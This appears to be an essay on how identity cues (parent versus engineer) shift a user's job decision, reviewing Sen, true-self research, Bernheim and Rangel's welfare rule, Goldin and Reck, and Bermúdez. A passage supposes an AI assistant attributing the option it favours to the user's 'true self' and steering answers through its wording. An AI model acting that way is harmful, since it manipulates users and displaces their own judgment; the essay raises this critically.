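The economist Amartya Sen argues that people can reason about which of their identities matters in a given situation. First Things' *More on Identities* summarizes the point with the example of a vegan academic, whose diet matters at dinner but not at a conference, where their expertise does. Settings make people think of a particular identity, as a cue does, but on Sen's view people can also ask whether it is the right one. If the user gets the offer during a day of programming, they can notice that they are thinking as an engineer and that the decision also concerns their family.

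Sen claims that identity is a matter of reasoned choice within constraints. In the job example, the user cannot choose to have no children, but can choose how much being a parent should count in the decision. *Identity, Reason and Choice* (Qizilbash, 2014) separates three meanings of identity: how people see themselves, how others see them, and which groups they belong to. The paper concludes that the constraints Sen's argument implies are minimal, which leaves people with a lot of freedom but little guidance. Being a parent and being an engineer are both plainly relevant to the job decision, but that does not settle how the user should weigh them.

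Sen was arguing against communitarians, who hold that people's ties to their communities partly make them who they are. One of them, the political philosopher Michael Sandel, argued in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) that people discover some of their attachments instead of choosing them, and that a self that stood apart from all its attachments would have no basis for choosing among them. It is plausible that parents discover their attachment to their children. The user probably never weighed whether to love theirs, and Frankfurt likewise thinks that people cannot start or stop loving by deciding to. If discovered identities have more authority than chosen ones, the user's answer as a parent might count more than their answer as an engineer.

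But many people choose to have children, and many discover a love of engineering that they could not give up at will, so the distinction does not neatly separate the two identities. Sen can also accept that people discover some identities and still insist that they have to decide how important each one is. People can find that they love their children and still not know whether ten more hours of work a week would be too many. Korsgaard adds that anyone who says people need particular ties is arguing on behalf of all human beings, and so already relies on an identity that everyone shares.

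Telling people what they value may make them feel they have discovered it themselves. A user who hears "You're someone who puts family first" and thinks "Yes, that's true" may be unable to tell whether they have recognized a value they already held or just accepted a new description of themselves.

### What observers call the true self

Many people believe that everyone has a true self, the deepest and most authentic part of who they are. If observers could reliably recognize a user's true self, they could tell the user which answer to trust. Psychologists have studied how observers decide what belongs to the true self.

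The Uehiro Centre discusses the philosopher Joshua Knobe's example of a man named Pierpont, who was attracted to men but disapproved of the attraction because of his church's teaching. Most philosophers would place his real self in the values he endorsed, while members of the public more often placed it in his desires. If the public was right, reflective endorsement does not identify the true self, and the first premise is doubtful.

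The experiments of Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) suggest another explanation. In their first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone who had changed, for example a neglectful father who became a devoted one, or the reverse. The changes were for the better, for the worse, or morally neutral, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a surface self made up of things learned from society, or from neither. They were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self.

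In the second study, liberals and conservatives read about changes such as becoming patriotic or ceasing to deny global warming. Each group tended to see the true self emerging in the changes it approved of. In a third study, people's values affected these judgments whether the behaviour came from a belief or a feeling. So members of the public who place Pierpont's true self in his desires may do so because they see nothing wrong with being gay, rather than because they think desires are generally deeper than values.

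Lee and Feldman's *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. The percentages below show how much of the variation in answers was associated with the effect, after excluding variation due to other factors in the analysis.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse change, choice between true and surface self | 39% | 20% |
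| Better or worse change, rating scale | 33% | 22% |
| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 4% | 35% |

The first effect was smaller in the replication, as effects usually are, but still large. The political effect was much larger than in the original study. One reason may be that the original study made everyone choose between liberal and conservative, while the replication also offered "independent" and "other", so the people who still called themselves liberal or conservative were probably more committed. American politics may also have become more divided between the studies.

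De Freitas and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, found the same tendency in three cultures that emphasize people's ties to one another. They found it even among misanthropes, who can think badly of people in general and still believe that people are good deep down.

An observer's sense of who somebody really is, however vivid, is therefore poor evidence of that person's true self, because it depends so much on what the observer thinks is good. This doesn't prove that true selves do not exist, since people could have them and still be biased about where they lie.

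### Claims to address someone's real self

A friend who tells the user "Deep down, you're a parent first" may therefore reveal more about their own values than about the user's. A friend who admires ambition might say the user is an engineer first. Lee and Feldman also found that people were slightly more likely to see the true self in changes that fitted social norms. Since parents are widely expected to put their children first, many observers would probably pick the parent as the true self without knowing much about this user.

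The same caution applies to an AI assistant that says "The real you wants to be home by six." These studies did not test AI models. But models learn from what people write and from their developers' ideas of good behaviour, so a model could easily learn to attribute the option it rates as better to the user's true self. Asking the assistant to work out what the user really values, without mentioning a true self, may not avoid the problem. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe earlier findings that people's judgments of what someone values, and even of whether that person is happy, depend on whether they approve of what the person does.

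The user's agreement would not confirm the claim, because people tend to think of their true self as good and readily accept a flattering account of it. Feeling authentic is not a reliable test either. Chen (2024), in *The Working Self-Concept and Authenticity*, argues that people feel authentic when they are true to whichever self is active at the time. On that view, the user can feel entirely genuine both at work and at home.

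Power also affects how authentic people feel. In one experiment that Chen describes, people who wrote about a time when they had power over someone felt more authentic than people who wrote about a time when someone had power over them. An engineer who leads a team might therefore feel more like themselves at work than at home simply because they have more power there. In another experiment, Gan and Chen found that people felt much less authentic in a close relationship after thinking about how the person they were in it differed from the person they hoped to become. Thinking about how that person differed from who they generally were had little effect. Feeling authentic may therefore depend partly on living up to an ideal, which is useful to know but doesn't show that someone has found their real self.

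An assistant can remind the user what they chose and what they said about it later, which is easier to check than a claim about who they really are. For example, "In March you turned down a promotion because of the hours, and in June you said you were glad you had" describes two events. The user can correct it, or explain that the promotion was a bad one for other reasons. It is hard to say what would count as a mistake in "The real you wants to be home by six".

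### The weakest premise

The first premise is too broad because any endorsement satisfies it, even one that a year of labels has produced. Rejecting it would let people discount some endorsements, but would not help them choose between two with respectable histories. The second premise may well be true, provided people can have several identities in mind at once. The third is false of many decisions, but it is true of enough of them that the sceptic still has a problem.

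The fourth premise is the weakest because it can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that people cannot step outside all their identities to judge between them, which is plausible and similar to what Frankfurt and Watson both say. But the sceptic's conclusion depends on the stronger reading, that only a standpoint outside all identities could give one endorsement more weight than another, and the sceptic has given no reason to believe that.

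The user can't consider the job from a completely neutral position, but can learn more by considering it from several. They can think about it at the office and at home, write down the reasons that come to mind in each place, and then look at both lists. An answer that takes account of both the child's six o'clock pick-up and the more interesting work has an advantage over one that overlooks either. So does an answer that fits what the user has cared about for years, or that they still accept after reconsidering it in several settings. Neither the parent's answer nor the engineer's has these advantages automatically. Judging answers by these advantages is also less arbitrary than using simple rules such as letting the latest preference win, which Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023) criticize in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*.

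The sceptic may still be right about some cases. The user could go through both lists, overlook nothing, and still lean towards the job at work and against it at home. Scanlon points out that when someone has sufficient reason for either option, telling them to decide who they are is just another way of telling them to make up their mind. This user could take the job or refuse it, and neither choice would be a mistake about who they are.

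## How to judge choices that change with the identity evoked

A user who has written down their reasons as an engineer and as a parent may still want a rule for choosing between the two answers. Shafir thinks a choice should reflect the whole self, and worries that settings that always evoke the same identity make decisions more extreme than a person's "true average".

That average is hard to calculate because it depends on how much weight each identity gets. In the job example, the longest acceptable week is 38 hours under the parent cue and 45.5 under the engineer cue. If both count equally, the average is 41.75 hours, and the user should refuse the 43-hour job. But a user who makes three quarters of their decisions at work might give the engineer's limit three times the weight of the parent's. That raises the average to about 43.6 hours, and the user should accept.

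Shafir's example of disability pay has the same difficulty. The number of American workers receiving it rose from 3 million in 1990 to over 5.5 million in 2002, partly because low-skilled workers lost their jobs and then applied with ailments they had ignored while employed. Shafir suggests that the benefit had appealed to them less while they thought of themselves as workers. If so, they may have been too proud to apply while working or too quick to apply once unemployed, and we can't tell which by appealing to the idea of a whole self.

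### Choices that hold under every cue

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid averaging. They are economists who wanted a way to judge people's welfare from their choices even when those choices conflict. Let $X$ be the set of options, $d$ a feature of the setting such as an identity cue, and $C(X,d)$ the options the person is willing to choose. Let $G$ be the collection of choice situations that count as evidence. Then $x$ is better than $y$ for the person, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

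$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

In words, the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. The table applies this rule to four possible jobs at the new salary.

| Working week | "As a parent" | No cue | "As an engineer" | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 hours | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 40 hours | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Undecided |
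| 43 hours | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Undecided |
| 50 hours | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The user should accept any week up to 38 hours and refuse any above 45.5. Between those limits, the rule gives no answer.

To tell whether something belongs to an option or to the setting in which it is chosen, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision for the user. The job would still take 43 hours a week, so the hours belong to the option, but the identity the user had in mind while choosing would no longer be present, so it belongs to the setting. By this test, "the job, chosen as a parent" and "the job, chosen as an engineer" are the same option, so one can't defend the user's choices as consistent by calling them different options.

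The rule never overrules a choice that counts as evidence, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property settles fewer comparisons. If the user had one stable ranking as a parent and another as an engineer, the rule would amount to requiring both rankings to agree, without assuming that anyone really contains several selves.

The rule's drawback is that it leaves the 43-hour job the user asked about undecided. Asking more questions would not help, because a new cue can widen the undecided range but never narrow it. If the user would work 48 hours "as someone with a mortgage", the range grows to ten hours. But if cues are as weak as in the experiments on environmental identity, the range will be small and few job offers will fall in it.

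### When to disregard an answer

Bernheim and Rangel allow an answer to be left out of $G$ if the person misunderstood the options, whether by overlooking or forgetting something, predicting the consequences wrongly, or failing to learn from experience. In one of their examples, an American in Britain looks left before stepping into the road, but the traffic comes from the right, so the choice to step out isn't evidence that the pedestrian wanted to be hit.

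If the user, when asked as an engineer, accepted the 43-hour job because they had forgotten that the after-school club closes at six, that answer can be discarded. The user refused the job both as a parent and without a cue, so the result is then a clear refusal. Discarding the parent's answer instead would leave the job undecided, because the user accepted it as an engineer and refused it without a cue.

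However, identity cues probably work partly by directing attention, so a determined critic could find an oversight behind either answer. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing what the person knows. If a user can say when the club closes and still accepts, they have not forgotten the closing time, and their answer should stand even if they give the closing time less weight than they would at home.

Two other ways to break the tie call for caution. One is to count the answers given under each cue and follow the majority. This is easy to manipulate, since an assistant could ask "as an engineer", "as a programmer" and "as a team leader" and outvote the parent. A person may also think most clearly in the rarest setting. The other is to ask the user which answer should count, but the user makes that choice in some setting too. If the user picks the engineer's answer at the office and the parent's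 at home, someone would have to choose between those picks, and the same problem would arise for that choice and every one after it.

### People whose answer stays the same

Most users will see only one version of a question, so an assistant cannot tell whose answer depends on the cue. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to learn something from such data. Suppose an assistant randomly gives 100 users the parent cue and 100 the engineer cue, and 40 users in the parent group and 70 in the engineer group accept the job.

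Assume that the cues move people in one direction only, so that nobody who accepts as a parent would refuse as an engineer. Then 40 in every 100 users would accept under either cue. The 30 who refuse as engineers would also refuse as parents, which leaves 30 whose answer depends on the cue. Among the 70 consistent users, the share who accept is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + (1 - 0.70)} = \frac{0.40}{0.70} \approx 57\%$$

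Goldin and Reck treat a choice that stays the same under both cues as the person's real preference. This fails if some other bias affects both answers. For instance, if the recruiter misled everyone about the hours, a user could accept the offer under both cues and still be mistaken.

The assumption that a cue moves everyone in the same direction is doubtful for identity cues, because "as a parent" makes some people think of bedtime and others of the rent. Suppose 10 in every 100 users would accept as parents but refuse as engineers. Then only 30 always accept and 20 always refuse, so 60 percent of consistent users accept. Without the assumption, 57 percent is only a minimum, and the true figure could be as high as 100 percent.

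Among all users, the share who really prefer the job is between 40 and 70 percent with the assumption, and between 10 and 100 percent without it. The range is wide because the 30 who follow the cue may differ from everyone else. Users who always accept may badly need the money, and users who always refuse may have a sick child. Those who follow the cue are more likely to face a close decision, or to be strongly attached to both work and family.

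Goldin and Reck found signs of such a difference in data on a company pension. When employees had to sign up, 49 percent joined, and when the company enrolled them automatically, 86 percent stayed in. By the calculation above, 78 percent of the consistent employees preferred to join. But groups with fewer consistent employees were also less enthusiastic about the pension. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 percent of the inconsistent employees preferred it. The estimate was 56 percent in a model where people accept the default when the decision matters little to them.

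These estimates could help a company that has to choose one default for all its staff. They are much less useful to a user who says yes as an engineer and no as a parent, because that user is one of the 30 whose answers change. Telling them that 57 percent of consistent users accept would replace their own unsettled preference with other people's.

### Letting the identity that lives with the result choose

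A job will last much longer than any identity cue, so perhaps people should choose one based on the identity they will have while doing it. People are less satisfied with a choice when they evaluate it under a different identity from the one they made it under, which gives this matching rule some support. The rule is also easy to follow when only one identity is involved, so an engineer buying a desk for the office can reasonably choose it as an engineer.

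For the job, either decision can satisfy the rule, because the decision itself determines which self will have more hours and so which self should choose. Suppose the user now works 33 hours a week and spends 38 waking hours with the children, and the ten extra working hours would all come out of family time. If the user refuses, they will spend more hours as a parent, so the parent should choose, and the parent refuses. If the user accepts, they will spend 43 hours at work and 28 with the children, so the engineer should choose, and the engineer accepts.

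Counting hours is a kind of majority vote. Mitrouchev and Buonomo discuss majority rules for conflicts between a person's earlier and later selves, and object that the selves may not deserve equal weight. The same objection applies to counting hours, since half an hour at bedtime may matter more to the user than an afternoon of meetings.

The person who experiences a result is not always the best judge of it, either. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Under the matching rule, a hungry person should choose the snack for a hungry afternoon, which favours the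 unhealthy one. Some people would say that hunger helps a person judge what the snack is worth, and others that it distorts their judgment. Infante and colleagues think the inconsistency alone cannot show which choice is more rational.

The rule also considers only the user's identities, although the choice will affect the children and the user's colleagues too. It works best as a reminder to imagine an ordinary workday in the new job, from the morning meeting to bedtime, before deciding.

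### Whether both valuations can be rational

Under the criteria so far, a change of answer is a problem to solve. But the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational for people to value an option differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both describe the same option. This conflicts with extensionality, a standard principle of decision theory that requires people to value the same thing equally however they describe it.

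One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, although he knows following the goddess's will means murdering her. Bermúdez does not think Agamemnon is confused. Each description of the killing brings out reasons that matter, and no neutral description would bring out all of them.

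The user may likewise prefer "working on the hardest problems in my field" to their current job, but prefer their current job to "missing bedtime twice a week". The new job fits both descriptions. On Bermúdez's view, the user can hold both preferences without error, and should consider the job under both descriptions together.

Some critics reply that this is an ordinary conflict of values and that the user hasn't finished ranking the options. They compare the user to Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil, who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for France. They argue that a theory of rational choice should explain how to combine such values, not just call both valuations rational. The objection is fair, since the user can only take the job or turn it down. Bermúdez's argument defends being torn as reasonable, but gives limited help with the decision.

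Other critics point out that people often don't choose how a question is framed. A user may reason well about the job as a parent, but only because the assistant happened to mention the children. The argument applies only to people who consider both descriptions, which is harder when an assistant names a single identity.

Another, simpler reply is that many framing effects are rational because wording carries information. Someone who says a basketball player "misses 60%" of shots probably thinks less of the player than someone who says the player "makes 40%", so it is rational for a listener to take the hint. For identity cues, this is the explanation that "as a parent" signals the expected answer. That signal is a good reason to change one's mind only if the assistant knows something relevant.

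### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Goldin and Reck assume that even people who follow a cue have a real preference that the cue does not change. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They use the term "preference purification" for attempts to work out what a person would choose without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control. In their view, doing this means treating each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, and nobody has explained how that agent would form consistent preferences.

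Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe goes to a cafeteria and picks cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also unlimited knowledge, perfect reasoning and complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give, but those facts may not determine how to weigh health against pleasure. If they don't, SuperReasoner can follow the same inclination as Joe without breaking any principle of good reasoning. Joe's choice would then depend on the display but contain no mistake to correct.

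If full rationality required ranking every pair of options, SuperReasoner could make up a ranking of cake and fruit. That ranking would be a new preference, and there would be no reason to think Joe had held it all along.

The argument seems even stronger for identity cues, because having children is relevant to a job with longer hours, while a cake's position has nothing to do with how good it is. This makes it harder to call the parent's answer, or the engineer's, a distortion. The argument still allows for mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made one, and the same would apply to a user who misread the salary.

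Bernheim and Rangel can accept much of this, because they do not claim that a hidden preference exists and they leave some comparisons undecided. Infante and colleagues reply that a rule that leaves comparisons undecided is not very helpful, and that discarding answers to settle more of them is close to purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticized the philosopher Daniel Hausman, among others, and he disputed their account. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, replaces the inner agent with structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reached them. This avoids an implausible picture of the mind, but the user could make their attitudes fit together by giving up either answer.

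According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, approaches differ mainly in whether they assume that what is good for people doesn't depend on context, or instead defer to what people choose. Someone who makes that assumption has to keep looking for one right answer about the job, while someone who defers has to accept both of the user's answers. In that case, the assistant's wording may determine which one the user acts on.

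### What an assistant could do

Naming no identity seems the natural way to follow Shafir's advice, because the assistant then adds no accidental influence of its own and doesn't have to guess what parents or engineers want. But the answer a user gives without a cue may still come from one identity, and it has no special authority under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The user could also miss a useful reminder. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking about the facts, for example "Who would collect the children on the days you work late?" That question still directs attention to the family, so the assistant should ask about the work too.

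Bernheim and Rangel's rule requires **asking under several identities**, and Bermúdez's argument also supports it. If the user gives the same answer each time, the choice does not depend on those cues. If the answers differ, the assistant should report the disagreement and not choose between them.

The order of the questions can affect the answers, so it may help to show the questions side by side. Shafir describes a study in which people awarded a robbery victim about $100,000 more if the robbery happened at a shop he rarely visited than at his usual one. When people saw both versions together, 90 percent said the victims should get the same amount. A user who sees both job questions together could similarly decide how much each consideration should count. But people live through events one at a time, so a comparison on a screen may misrepresent how a late evening at work will feel.

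The assistant also has to decide which identities to include, and stereotyping is most likely at this step. If it asks women to answer "as a mother" more often than it asks men to answer "as a father", women will hear a reason to refuse more often, even if the two phrases have the same effect. A user may also resent a question about their ethnicity or religion in a conversation about a job, particularly if the assistant inferred it. Limiting the questions to roles the user has brought up reduces this risk, but leaves out roles they forgot to mention.

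**Letting the user choose the identity** gives them more control than having the assistant pick a cue. It suits anyone who wants to defer to the user's choices, and users who find the matching rule convincing can apply it. But a user at the office may choose to answer as an engineer because that identity is already in mind, which is the regress that Bernheim and Rangel describe. A user who has already decided could also pick whichever identity supports that decision. The assistant should therefore treat the choice of identity as one more piece of evidence and allow "both" as an answer.

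Both Bernheim and Rangel's rule and Goldin and Reck's calculation require a record of the identity cue. An assistant could save the cue along with the reply and tell the user, "I asked you that as a parent, which may have affected your answer." This disclosure does not decide between the answers, and it might lead the user to dismiss a sound worry about the children as a product of the wording. The assistant can partly address that risk by offering to ask again another day without the phrase "as a parent".
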